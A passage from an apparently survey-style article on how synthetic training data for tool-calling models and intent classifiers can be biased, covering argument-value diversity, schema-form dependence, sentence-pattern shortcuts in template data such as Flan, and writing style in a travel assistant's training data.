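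Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, assigned the labels. To check them, two experts annotated 200 samples, 50 from each of the three datasets and 50 from a new one that Shi and colleagues built. For each kind of label, Gemini agreed with at least one expert in 97% to 100% of cases. This test is lenient because either answer counts as correct when the experts disagree. Still, errors of a few per cent would not change the overall results.

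It is less clear how far these proportions are from real use, because the analysis counts each distinct tool once, however many requests use it, and includes no sample of users' requests. People may well look things up far more often than they change things. A dataset with few write tools is a problem mainly because mistakes with these tools, such as cancelling the wrong order, tend to do more harm than lookup mistakes.

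Shi and colleagues were also promoting their own competing dataset, GAIS. They took the code of tools written for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to software, and had a model turn it into programs that run offline. A tool that deletes records, for example, can then run without an account or real records. GAIS has harder tools and a more even mix of tool types. But they discarded any set of tools in which every tool scored 1 or 2 on the same difficulty scale, which explains part of the difference in difficulty.

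Shi and colleagues then trained copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 7,000 examples from each dataset. On the basic multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool calling, the copy trained on GAIS scored 37.0%, compared with 35.0% for Nemotron, 5.0% for ToolACE and 0.5% for ToolLLM. Nemotron's tools are also mostly easy read tools, so the mix of tools cannot explain most of these differences. Shi and colleagues attribute part of ToolLLM's failure to conversations that neglect steps such as summarising the results for the user.

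A comparison within GAIS gives more direct evidence. Training on examples that involved write tools produced a better model than training on examples that only used tools to read information. The full dataset did better than either part, but it was also larger.

### The values that fill the arguments

A dataset can have thousands of tools and still repeat the same few values in their arguments. Greenstein and colleagues sampled 20 values for each of several types of argument. In the ToolACE sample, 11 of the 20 currency values included US dollars, and nine of the 20 TikTok usernames were versions of "John Doe". When they repeatedly asked an unguided model to fill in the same currency arguments, 17 of its 20 answers included dollars.

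Replacing the values with ones proposed by a language model did not reliably make them more varied. For each example, Greenstein and colleagues had a model propose four versions with different names, places or other values, and picked one at random. They scored how evenly each set of 20 values was spread over groups of similar values, on a scale where 4.32 means that no two are alike. APIGen's average score fell from 3.84 to 3.54. ToolACE's rose slightly, from 3.40 to 3.44, but its currencies became less varied. The model probably often replaced unusual values with values it tends to generate. This would also explain why APIGen's email addresses, which were varied to begin with, lost the most variety.

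Greenstein and colleagues tested rewording in the same way, choosing at random among four paraphrases of each request. ToolACE became slightly more varied overall. They judged APIGen to be unchanged or slightly worse, although its sentence structures became more varied. A rephrasing model that receives one request at a time has no access to its earlier outputs, so it cannot detect when it is repeating the same opening across many requests.

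### Keeping the candidates that add most

The method that Greenstein and colleagues propose takes into account what the dataset already contains. It is greedy, meaning that it makes the best choice at each step without planning ahead. A language model proposes several candidates, a filter removes invalid ones, and the program keeps the candidate that raises the diversity of the collection most. If E is the existing collection and D measures its diversity, the gain from adding a candidate c is:

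gain(c) = D(E ∪ {c}) − D(E)

Suppose the collection contains USD three times and EUR once, and D is entropy, a measure of how evenly items are spread over categories. The collection's entropy is 0.81. Adding another USD lowers it to 0.72, adding EUR raises it to 0.97, and adding NOK (the Norwegian krone) raises it to 1.37, so the program keeps NOK.

Early in the process, the collection has few values to compare with, so even adding "London" after "New York City" would look like a large gain. To prevent this, the model lists 25 possible values, and the program randomly picks five as candidates and temporarily treats the other 20 as if they were already in the collection. Common values are likely to be among those 20, which gives a city such as Nairobi a better chance of being chosen early.

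Once the program has a tool call, a model writes five requests for it in each of five rounds, and another model rejects any that do not fit the call. The program ranks the rest on eight measures of vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning, then combines the rankings. The results and the reasons for rejection guide the next round. For example, a call for the salary of a software engineer in Melbourne appears both as a plain ten-word question and as a 42-word request from a city planner who wants to assess the effect on house prices.

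The resulting 20 currency values were all different, and only one included the US dollar. They are more diverse than ToolACE's values but not necessarily closer to real use, since people presumably ask about dollars more often than about the Bulgarian lev, which also appears once. The score can also miss repeated formats. The new TikTok usernames got the highest possible score, yet 19 of the 20 join a nickname to a number with an underscore, as in "CamperCindy_2045" and "YogaYogi_2033". A model trained on them would see few other username formats.

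Greater variety did not obviously make the examples less correct. When people rated 100 examples from each dataset for quality, the new data averaged 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ToolACE and 0.80 for APIGen.

### Results of training on more varied data

Greenstein and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on their 1,793 examples and on samples of the same size from ToolACE and APIGen. They tested it on the "non-live" part of BFCL, which consists of questions written by experts. Accuracy was as follows:

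| Request | Greenstein and colleagues | ToolACE | APIGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool offered, one call needed | 82.0% | 78.3% | 61.5% |
| Several tools offered, one call needed | 91.0% | 79.0% | 82.0% |
| One tool offered, several calls needed | 82.0% | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| Several tools offered, several calls needed | 80.0% | 55.0% | 83.5% |
| No suitable tool offered | 92.9% | 95.4% | 97.5% |
| All | 85.2% | 77.8% | 77.1% |

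The older datasets still led in two categories. APIGen led by only seven questions out of 200 when a request needed several calls and the model had several tools to choose from. Both older datasets did better when the right response was to call no tool. The model trained on the new data called one anyway on 17 of these 240 questions, compared with 11 for ToolACE and 6 for APIGen. For instance, it called a tool for searching lawsuits when asked about traffic laws in Texas. This is surprising because Greenstein and colleagues had deliberately included unsuitable tools that resemble the right one in their training examples.

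These lookalike tools also make it harder to tell what caused the overall gain. The datasets differ in their tools, filters and the alternatives they offer, as well as in the variety of their values and wording. A cleaner test would keep each call and its list of tools fixed and change only the wording, as Herzig and Berant did with database queries. BFCL's requests are less varied than the new dataset on most measures, so a high score on BFCL does not show that the model can handle an obscure currency or stock.

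### What personas leave out

Greenstein and colleagues avoided a fixed list of user types because someone would have to adapt it to each new domain. *HumanMCP* (Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues, 2026) used such a list to write requests for about 2,800 MCP tools. The dataset was built to test whether models pick the right tool, not to train them, but such personas are also a common way to add variety to training data.

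The five personas differ mainly in how much they know about the tool. The novice describes a problem in everyday words, three others know their goal, the kind of tool they need or the exact function it should perform, and the expert names the tool. GPT-4o-mini wrote a request for a given tool and persona, and the larger GPT-4o checked whether the request suited the tool, fitted the persona and sounded natural. If the request failed, GPT-4o-mini tried again using GPT-4o's comments, up to two times.

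Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting language is cleaner and more uniform than what people write, with too few typos, sentence fragments, unconventional phrasings and switches between languages. The dataset is entirely in English and reflects the style of the GPT-4 family. Each persona also stays the same, whereas real users mix expert and novice behaviour and change their phrasing as they learn or as their mood shifts.

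A sixth persona would not necessarily help, since these personas specify only how well the user knows the tool, and a novice and an expert can both type "wether palo alto tmrw". The check for natural language may even count against a fragment or a misspelling. APIGen addresses typing directly, with some prompts that call for misspelled or ambiguous requests.

Laddha and colleagues chose not to add such errors. They argue that many deployed systems rewrite a user's message before searching for a tool, so the search step receives clean text. This argument may be reasonable for a test of tool search, but it is a weaker reason to leave errors out of training data for a model that reads users' messages directly.

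## Models trained on one form of a tool schema

A schema can bias training data through its form as well as its contents. Two developers can define the same operations but group them into different tools, or name them and arrange their arguments differently. A dataset generated from one schema usually contains only one of these forms, and a model that comes to depend on that form may fail when other software offers the same operations in another form.

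### Rewording names and descriptions

Rastogi, Zang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Scalable Multi-Domain Conversational Agents*, wanted a single assistant that could work with any service, including new ones. Their model therefore receives the conversation along with the service's schema, which describes each operation and argument in plain English. To train and test such models, they built the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, which has more than 16,000 training conversations about flights, restaurants, banking and other subjects.

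Google Research generated each conversation in the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset in stages. Two programs, one playing the user and one the assistant, exchanged formal actions to produce an outline. Templates then turned each action into a sentence. For example, INFORM(location=$x) became "I want to eat in $x". Google Research's *Introducing the Schema-Guided Dialogue Dataset for Conversational Assistants* reports about 50 templates per service. Finally, a crowd worker reworded the whole conversation to make it natural and coherent. Workers had to copy the argument values exactly so that a program could find and label them in the new text.

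The rewording added variety to the conversations but not to the schemas, which a few people had written in a uniform style. The test set included services that were meant to be new to the model, but *SGD-X* (Lee, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) found that 71% of these services' operation names and 65% of their argument names also appeared in the training schemas. A model could therefore do well on the test by recognising familiar names.

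To remove this advantage, Lee and colleagues had more than 400 crowd workers write new names from the descriptions and new descriptions from the names. This produced five rewordings of each of the 45 schemas, while the conversations stayed the same. Lee and colleagues then tested two models trained on the original schemas, counting a turn as correct only if the model got every detail of the user's request right. On the reworded schemas, average accuracy fell from 60.5% to 49.9% for one model and from 72.6% to 64.0% for the other. In one conversation about the weather in Portland, the second model missed the city after the schema entry "city - Name of the city" became "city name - Name of place".

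Lee and colleagues also retrained both models with extra versions of the schemas, made by translating them into Mandarin, Korean or Japanese and back. Accuracy on the reworded schemas rose to 54.1% and 70.8%. Adding schemas with randomly replaced and reordered words did not help, so the gain probably came from realistic variety rather than from seeing the same conversations more often.

Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Hammer*, found a similar dependence on names in tool calling. When they replaced the names of functions and arguments with random strings, a small tool-calling model did much worse, even though the descriptions still contained all the necessary information. Their own model, trained with such random names, declined much less.

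### One operation in several forms

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, changed the structure of schemas as well as their wording. One of their operations sets a thermostat. To heat the upstairs to 21 degrees, a model has to make one of the following calls, depending on the schema:

- Separate tool: set_thermostat(zone="upstairs", mode="heat", temperature=21)
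- Option of a merged tool: execute(operation="set_thermostat", set_thermostat::zone="upstairs", set_thermostat::mode="heat", set_thermostat::temperature=21)
- Nested arguments: set_thermostat(options={zone: "upstairs", mode: "heat", temperature: 21})
- Transaction: one call to open a transaction, one each to enter the zone, mode and temperature, and one to confirm

Liu and colleagues defined nine kinds of rewrite. They merged tools or split them, for example into one tool for heating and another for cooling. They changed how individual tools were presented by nesting arguments, renaming the tool, removing descriptions or reordering arguments. They also spread an operation over several calls by turning it into a transaction, making the model look up an identifier for a value such as "upstairs", or making it request a list of operations before using one.

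They made 31 new schemas from these, in addition to the original. A program translates every call back into the original operation. For each request, they ran the correct calls through each schema and checked that the same operations took place and left the simulated devices in the same state.

The test has 2,748 requests covering 168 operations in 12 domains, such as home heating, car controls and calendars. Liu and colleagues made the requests by filling templates and having a Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reword them twice, with a persona, irrelevant remarks and filler. The median request is 80 words long, far longer than most people would use to set a thermostat, so the scores may not carry over to real use. The comparison between schemas is more reliable because every schema is tested on the same requests.

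### Results across 32 schemas

A request counted as a success only if the model carried out exactly the right operations with the right values. If a call did not fit the schema, the model received an error message and could try again. The test covered all 32 schemas for nine open models and 13 for two closed models, gpt-6-luna and GLM-5.3-Flash.

Success on the same requests ranged from 0% to 97%. Merging each domain's operations into one tool, with each operation as an option, lowered the open models' success by a median of 19 points. Splitting tools lowered it much less. With merging, Gemma-4-12B fell from 79% with separate tools to zero and Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 77% to 7%, while Qwen2.5-32B lost only one point.

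Removing descriptions, reordering arguments, and nesting arguments while each operation kept its own tool each changed success rates by at most 4 points. But when all of a domain's operations were merged into one tool with one nested set of arguments, every open model lost between 19 and 73 points. Replacing tool names with codes such as fn_1748c5 halved Qwen2.5-7B's success rate, from 54% to 27%, but changed the other open models' success rates by at most 3 points. Current models thus seem to handle new names better than the models Lee and colleagues tested, at least when the descriptions remain.

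Spreading an operation over several calls caused the largest losses. Qwen3-4B's success rate dropped from 77% to 28% with transactions and to 7% when it had to request a list of operations first. The newest open models handled both. Each of the two closed models had a success rate that varied by 32 points across schema forms and was lowest with schemas that presented all 168 operations at once.

In many failures, the model chose the right operation but wrote the call in the wrong form. With merged tools, Qwen3-4B often called set_thermostat directly instead of selecting it as an option of "execute". When a program carried out such calls anyway, success rose by 38 points.

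Liu and colleagues also rewrote the tools in existing tests. On multi-turn tasks from BFCL, full merging reduced the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B from 73% to 6%, although it had lost only one point on the synthetic requests. Part of the difference is probably because, in the BFCL run, a program dropped invalid calls without returning an error message or letting the model try again.

Liu and colleagues call all of this variation schema bias, but some forms are simply harder to use. A transaction turns one thermostat call into five. If a model gets each call right 98% of the time and cannot correct mistakes, it will complete three calls 94% of the time but fifteen calls only 74% of the time. A longer list of tools also makes it harder to choose the right one. Showing Qwen3-4B all 168 tools instead of only those for one domain lowered its success rate from 77% to 71%, even though the tools kept their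 original names and structure.

### Training on one schema or several

Released models differ in size, design and training method as well as training data, so comparing them cannot show whether the data caused their dependence on form. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B on 2,000 requests from eight of the domains. They used only the original schema for some copies and a mixture of seven schemas, including the original, for others.

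They used two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce correct sequences of calls. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts and receives a reward for carrying out the right operations. The table gives average success over three training runs on all 12 domains:

| Schema used in the test | Before training | Fine-tuning, original schema | Fine-tuning, mixture | Reinforcement learning, original schema | Reinforcement learning, mixture |
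|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 79% | 69% | 82% | 81% |
| One merged tool per domain | 36% | 47% | 70% | 47% | 79% |
| All 168 operations in 12 merged tools | 66% | 40% | 66% | 71% | 71% |
| Transaction | 28% | 18% | 51% | 30% | 62% |
| Identifier lookup | 77% | 64% | 73% | 83% | 88% |
| List of operations first | 7% | 2% | 74% | 13% | 75% |

Most of the bias remained after training on the original schema with either method. Training on the mixture greatly improved success with the hardest forms it contained. The requests were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the form of the schemas in the training data.

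Fine-tuning on the original schema also made the model worse at using some other forms. Before training, it scored 11 points higher with the original schema than with the 12 merged tools, and afterwards it scored 39 points higher. This is direct evidence that training on one form can increase a model's dependence on it, although Qwen3-4B had most of its weaknesses before this training. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B in two ways on a fixed set of tools, then changed the tools' names, call format and behaviour. Performance fell after both kinds of training, and the fine-tuned model was especially prone to rely on memorised names.

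Fine-tuning on the mixture lowered success with the original schema by 8 points on average. The drop was inconsistent, with four runs ending between 42% and 84%. On Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning on an earlier mixture improved success with every form Liu and colleagues tested.

The drop in performance also depended on how requests were worded. The training requests were plain template sentences, unlike the long, reworded test requests. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same calls with either template sentences or colloquial rewordings, then tested them with ten schemas in the four domains left out of training. Models trained on 500 reworded examples averaged 68.0%, while those trained on 4,000 template examples averaged 60.7%.

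Reinforcement learning on the mixture raised success with the hard forms without lowering it on the others. But one version of reinforcement learning, when trained on transactions alone, reduced success with identifier lookups from 77% to 63%. The method also depended on letting the model move far from its starting point. With a small penalty for moving away, training on an earlier mixture raised success with the list-first schema to only 25%, compared with 75% without the penalty.

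### Forms missing from the training data

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of Qwen3-4B on seven kinds of change to see whether the gains would extend to other schemas. Success rose by 14.6 points on the trained changes and by 8.8 points on new combinations of them. It rose by 11.2 points on a stronger version of a trained change, in which five tools instead of two each covered part of a number's range. It fell by 2.4 points on new kinds of merging and splitting, and rose by only 1.2 points on new ways of organising the whole catalogue.

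They conclude that training repairs performance on a form only when that form appears in the data. Some of their other results do not fit this rule. Fine-tuning on transactions alone raised success with fully merged tools from 37% to 75%, above the 69% from an earlier mixture that contained merged tools. It also raised success with the list-first schema from 7% to 35%. Some untrained forms therefore improve, but a developer cannot assume that a particular one will.

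The gains were much smaller outside the synthetic test. After reinforcement learning on the mixture, scores on the rewritten versions of existing tests rose by an average of 3 points for forms in the training data and 0.3 points for the others.

Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) argue in *One Task, Many Interfaces* that training on a mixture of schema forms only widens the range of forms a model depends on, because training still scores each example separately. Their method presents the same request with two equivalent schemas and penalises the model when its preferences among matching tools differ. A trained agent's accuracy fell by nearly 25% when schemas changed in ways not seen in training, and the method recovered 10.5%.

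### Preferences from earlier training

These preferences may also come from pretraining, not only from tool-calling data. *Don’t Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2026) describes a method that prompts a model several times to name a tool from its description, then gives the tool the name around which the answers cluster. This improved accuracy by up to 17% without retraining, which suggests that models favour names that resemble those in their pretraining text.

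To test how exposure to a tool's description affects a model's choice of tools, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (*BiasBusters*, 2025) continued training Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) filled with the description of one language-detection tool. When the model then had to choose among five tools that could do the same job, it picked this one 12.8% of the time, up from 0.6%. That was still below the 20% that an even choice would have given.

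## Sentence patterns that become cues for a subject

A model can learn to rely on the form of users' sentences as well as the form of the schema. Suppose one person writes the home assistant's calendar templates as questions, such as "Could you add {event} on {day}?", and another writes the music templates as commands, such as "Play {song} in the {room}". Every question in the training data is then about the calendar and every command is about music, so a model can identify the subject from the sentence form alone. This shortcut works on every training sentence but fails when a user asks, "Could you put on Yellow Submarine?"

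Template-based data are prone to this problem because each template usually belongs to one operation. In the three-domain example, none of the 20 health templates can produce a sentence about music. A model should use differences in vocabulary to tell the subjects apart, but grammar is a much less reliable guide because people can ask for almost anything in almost any form of sentence.

### When a pattern gives away the subject

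*Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) labels each word of a text with its part of speech and defines a syntactic template as a sequence of labels that recurs often in a collection of texts. Syntactic templates are more abstract than templates with blanks. In the home assistant, "Play Yellow Submarine in the kitchen" and "Put Maria Lopez in the calendar" would come from different templates with blanks, but both have the sequence verb, proper noun, proper noun, preposition, determiner, noun. Models pick up such patterns from their training data. About 76% of the patterns in model-written text also appeared in the pretraining data, compared with 35% of those in human-written text.

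A later project, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, defines when a pattern becomes a misleading cue. A pattern t is a spurious cue for a subject d if it is much more frequent within that subject than in the whole dataset:

P(t | d) ≫ P(t)

By Bayes' rule, the ratio of these two frequencies is also the factor by which the pattern raises the probability of the subject:

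P(d | t) = P(d) · P(t | d) / P(t)

Suppose 20% of the training sentences are about the calendar. If a pattern occurs in half of the calendar sentences and in 10% of all sentences, the ratio of the two rates is 5, and a sentence with this pattern is certain to be about the calendar. If the pattern occurs in 12% of the calendar sentences instead, the ratio is 1.2 and the probability that the sentence is about the calendar is 24%, so the model has to use the words to identify the subject.

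### One pattern for each kind of fact

To test whether models learn such cues, Shaib and colleagues built a dataset of 21,606 examples from facts derived from Wikipedia. Each fact links two names or terms through one of 17 relations. The relation "country", for example, links Paris to France. Each relation has its own part-of-speech pattern, so the pattern always identifies the subject. The sentence for "country" is "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". The wording is deliberately vague, because a phrase like "is located in" would also have pointed to geography.

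They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, in sizes of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The models then had to complete sentences with the missing name or term. Shaib and colleagues tested five versions of each sentence, which they illustrate with a simpler question:

- Exact: "Where is Paris located?" keeps the wording used in training.
- Synonym: "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" keeps the pattern and the meaning.
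- Antonym: "Where is Paris undefined?" keeps the pattern but breaks the meaning.
- Disfluent: "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" fills the pattern with random words.
- Paraphrase: "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" keeps the meaning but changes the pattern.

They also tested each fact with sentences that belonged to another relation. For example, the model had to name the country Paris is in after a sentence that the training data had used only for genres. The table gives the share of correct answers for models that were instruction-tuned before this experiment. "Own" means the sentence belonged to the fact's own relation, and "other" means it belonged to a different one.

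| Version | 1B, own | 1B, other | 7B, own | 7B, other | 13B, own | 13B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The largest model scored 0.94 with the exact training sentence for the relation being tested, but only 0.40 with the exact training sentence for another relation. Larger models scored higher on paraphrases of a relation's own sentence, from 0.53 at 1 billion parameters to 0.84 at 13 billion. But the 13-billion model scored only 0.50 on paraphrases of another relation's sentence. Instruction tuning made little difference to the main result, the drop in score when the exact wording came from another relation. Models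 without it lost 45 to 57 points, compared with 41 to 54 for the models in the table. But it raised scores on paraphrases of a relation's own sentence by 3 to 15 points.

Antonyms scored almost the same as synonyms when the sentence belonged to the fact's own relation, which suggests that meaning had little effect on the models. But some antonym sentences changed the meaning less than intended. In the one for "country", Paris is "perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" France. Lacking a detachment is much like having a connection, so the two reversals cancel out.

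Grammar alone was not enough either. The disfluent sentences have the same part-of-speech pattern as the training sentences, yet the largest model completed only 13% of them correctly. Zewe reports in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* (MIT News) that models often gave the correct answer to complete nonsense, but in this experiment they rarely did. The models probably relied on the pattern together with typical words. The paraphrase for "country" drops the pattern but keeps the phrase "fundamental association", which may be why paraphrases from another relation also misled the largest model.

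The vague wording is a further difficulty, because Paris is in both a country and a continent, and an "association" could refer to either. Only the form of the sentence indicates which answer is correct in the training data, so treating each form as a code for a relation helps a model predict the answer. Some of the wrong answers fit this explanation. Given Catalonia in the sentence for "instance of", which links a thing to its type, one model answered "province" where the test expected Spain. The sentence also ended in "its corresponding", which fits a word like "province" better than the name of a country. The experiment therefore shows that models of all three sizes readily learn a link between sentence form and subject, but it is weaker evidence that they would follow that link when the wording clearly indicates a different subject.

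### Models trained on the Flan collection

Real training sets rarely have just one pattern per subject. Flan, the best-known collection built from templates, turns existing datasets into instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) wrote ten templates for each of 62 datasets and picked one at random for each example. Up to three of the ten reverse the task, for instance by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a review is positive. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version with 1,836 tasks and 15 million examples.

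Flan varies the wording of instructions within each dataset, but each dataset has its own templates. In *flan2021 submix original subset v2*, a published sample of the collection, tweets come with "What is the sentiment of this tweet?" or "How would the sentiment of this tweet be described?", while a news article comes with "Write highlights for this article:". A model could learn to associate the form of an instruction with a dataset instead of using the instruction's meaning. Wei and colleagues tested an extreme case by replacing the instruction with the name of the task and dataset during training. The resulting model did substantially worse on new kinds of task than one trained on real instructions.

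Shaib and colleagues looked for the shortcut in OLMo-2-7B, which had trained on part of Flan, and in three models whose training data are not public. They did not know exactly which examples and templates had occurred together in training, so they used each model's answers as a guide. They tried every example with every template they had extracted, and counted a pairing as within the subject if the model answered correctly and as outside it otherwise. They left out examples that the model got right with every template. Then they reworded the templates as in the first experiment and compared the two groups.

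The table shows the results with synonyms for two Flan datasets. The Sentiment140 task is to classify a tweet as positive or negative, and the E-SNLI task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model | Sentiment140, within | Sentiment140, outside | E-SNLI, within | E-SNLI, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
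| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

OLMo-2-7B also lost 17 points on a news summarisation dataset and 23 on a common-sense dataset. Part of these drops comes from how Shaib and colleagues formed the groups. If a model does poorly on "How would the sentiment of this tweet be described?" simply because the question is awkward, many pairings with this template count as outside the subject, and a version with synonyms will probably do badly too. The scores would then differ between the groups even if the model had learned no link between patterns and subjects.

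The results for the other versions also only partly fit the explanation. By Shaib and colleagues' criteria, a model that relies on grammar should do well within the subject even on the versions with antonyms and random words, but OLMo-2-7B scored only 0.46 and 0.15 on these for Sentiment140. That looks more like their description of a model that connects particular words with a subject. Varying the grammar would not remove a shortcut based on words.

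The evidence from the other three models is weaker still, because nobody outside the companies can confirm that these models were trained on Flan. If they were not, a difference between two groups of templates cannot come from Flan's patterns, and may only mean that some instructions are easier for the model than others. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative, and those results are also mixed. Llama-4-Maverick shows almost no drop with synonyms, which they take as a sign that it had memorised the answers. On E-SNLI, GPT-4o scored 0.89 within the subject with antonyms, twice its score with synonyms. Some of the groups may also be tiny, since Llama-4-Maverick's four scores within Sentiment140 are all multiples of one sixth and GPT-4o-mini's are all multiples of one eighth. None of the models tested was a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering.

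### Variety within each subject

Shaib and colleagues recommend varying sentence patterns within each subject, not just across the dataset. An invented example with 800 sentences shows the difference:

| Pattern | Dataset A, calendar | Dataset A, music | Dataset B, calendar | Dataset B, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command ("Play …") | 0 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Question ("Could you …?") | 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
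| Statement ("I'd like …") | 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Fragment ("yellow submarine, kitchen") | 0 | 200 | 100 | 100 |

Both datasets contain each pattern 200 times, so any measure based only on the overall mix of patterns gives them the same score. However, the pattern always identifies the subject in dataset A, while in dataset B it gives no information about the subject because every pattern is equally common in both subjects.

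Dataset A also shows that several patterns per subject are not enough if no other subject uses them. Flan has the same weakness because each of its datasets has ten templates but shares few of them with the others. Each subject should therefore have varied patterns that other subjects also use. When adding a template for one operation, a developer can check whether its sentence form would suit the other operations.

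A sentence pattern need not be exactly as common in one subject as in another. People may use more fragments for music than for the calendar, and a dataset that removed every such difference would no longer resemble real use. If a pattern is only slightly more common in one subject, training gives a model little incentive to ignore the words. The same reasoning applies to differences of style, which can also become cues for a type of request.

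According to Zewe, Shaib and colleagues did not test any remedy, so their rule is a recommendation, not a finding. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) tested variety more directly in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*. They trained four models on 48 datasets, using either one template per dataset or several, and evaluated them on 11 datasets with new kinds of task. Even the training set with one template per dataset was varied overall, because it contained templates for all 48 datasets.

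Sadrieh and Štefánik scored how closely the answers matched the correct ones, from 0 to 1, and looked at each model's score on its worst template. Using several templates per dataset raised this score from 0.210 to 0.363 for Llama3.2-1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 for Qwen3-0.6B. Because more templates also meant more training, they trained single-template versions for about as long. Those versions scored 0.242 and 0.354, so longer training explains a minority of the gain. For the larger Llama3.1-8B, several templates did not help and in some cases lowered the worst score. With every method, the gap between the best and worst templates still amounted to 40% to 57% of performance.

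These results support variety within each dataset, but they do not isolate the cue that Shaib and colleagues describe. A model may handle new instructions better simply because it has seen more ways of phrasing them. *PAFT* (2025) likewise reports that training with a fixed instruction harms performance on new wordings, and that drawing instructions at random from a varied set helps. None of this work compares templates shared by several subjects, as in dataset B, with templates used for only one subject, as in dataset A.

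A few extra templates may bring most of the benefit of using many. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, trained two small models with one, two, three or all available templates per dataset (about six on average). Performance generally improved with more templates, but each addition tended to help less than the one before. Picking a better single template was no substitute, because the best template for one model was also the best for the other in only about 30% of the datasets.

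Longpre and colleagues tested another kind of variety, using the same material for more than one task. In Flan, for example, a model may have to write a review to match a rating, as well as predict a rating from a review. Removing these reversed tasks from the training data lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, from 50.3% to 41.7%. Reversed tasks may weaken the link between a kind of text and a task, but they also teach the model more tasks.

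A developer can check for shortcuts before training the main model. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes such a check for synthetic legal communications. A simple classifier predicts the label from surface features alone, such as a text's length or whether it contains a certain phrase. It must do no better than it would with randomly shuffled labels. The developers also plant some cues to make sure the check can find them. Adding part-of-speech patterns to the features would extend the check to grammar.

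The test data also need separate templates. *Sanitizing Synthetic Training Data Generation for Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (2020) examines a dataset generated from templates. An earlier evaluation had split the dataset's questions at random between training and testing, so the same templates appeared in both parts and a model could score well by memorising them. The dataset did not record which template had produced each question, so separating the questions by template afterwards meant guessing the template from the text.

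## Writing style in a travel assistant's training data

A classifier can use a language model's writing style as a cue, just as it can use a sentence pattern. If a model wrote all the training messages for one kind of request and people wrote the rest, the classifier may learn to recognise the author instead of the request. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues, at the University of Amsterdam and Booking.com, examined how much writing style matters in a travel assistant's training data.

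Their task is intent classification, in which a classifier picks the intent of each user message from a fixed list so that the assistant can call the right program. "Can I change my flight?" might belong to the intent change_booking. A reply to one of the assistant's questions keeps the intent of the original request, so "two adults" can belong to a hotel search or a flight search.

### Conversations written from definitions

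GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the conversations without real examples. Its prompt defined an intent, such as reserving a hotel, and listed the details the assistant must collect, such as the city and the check-in date. The model wrote one to five exchanges about this intent, then continued the conversation with another intent.

The prompt could also include two kinds of attribute. Topic attributes specify what the user wants, for example the destination, the number of travellers or "a manual hatchback with basic insurance". Style attributes specify how the user writes. Here is an invented request in three styles:

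- Keyword query: "hotel vienna 2 people breakfast"
- Slang: "hey need somewhere to crash in vienna w my mate, gotta have brekkie"
- Aggressive: "Find me a hotel in Vienna right now. Two people, and breakfast had better be included."

A different topic attribute might replace Vienna with Cape Town but keep the same sentence form. A language model suggested the styles, and the researchers edited the list. A program then picked styles at random, so no style was tied to a particular intent.

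### Style and topic compared

Abbasiantaeb and colleagues generated 1,000 conversations with each combination of attributes. They used them to train two small classifiers, Llama-3.2-1B and DistilRoBERTa, and tested these on human messages from two sources. One was a company's trip-planning assistant, whose data are private. The other was part of the public Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, in which crowd workers had reworded template sentences. Accuracy was as follows:

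| Attributes in the prompt | Llama, company | Llama, public | DistilRoBERTa, company | DistilRoBERTa, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 74.8% | 63.4% | 79.5% |
| Topic only | 71.5% | 76.6% | 59.5% | 76.4% |
| Style only | 75.1% | 78.1% | 66.2% | 81.3% |
| Topic and style | 72.2% | 77.4% | 67.1% | 78.5% |

Style attributes helped in all four cases, most with Llama on the company data. Topic attributes alone helped Llama less and made DistilRoBERTa worse on both datasets. Adding topics to styles lowered accuracy in three cases and raised it by 0.9 points in the fourth.

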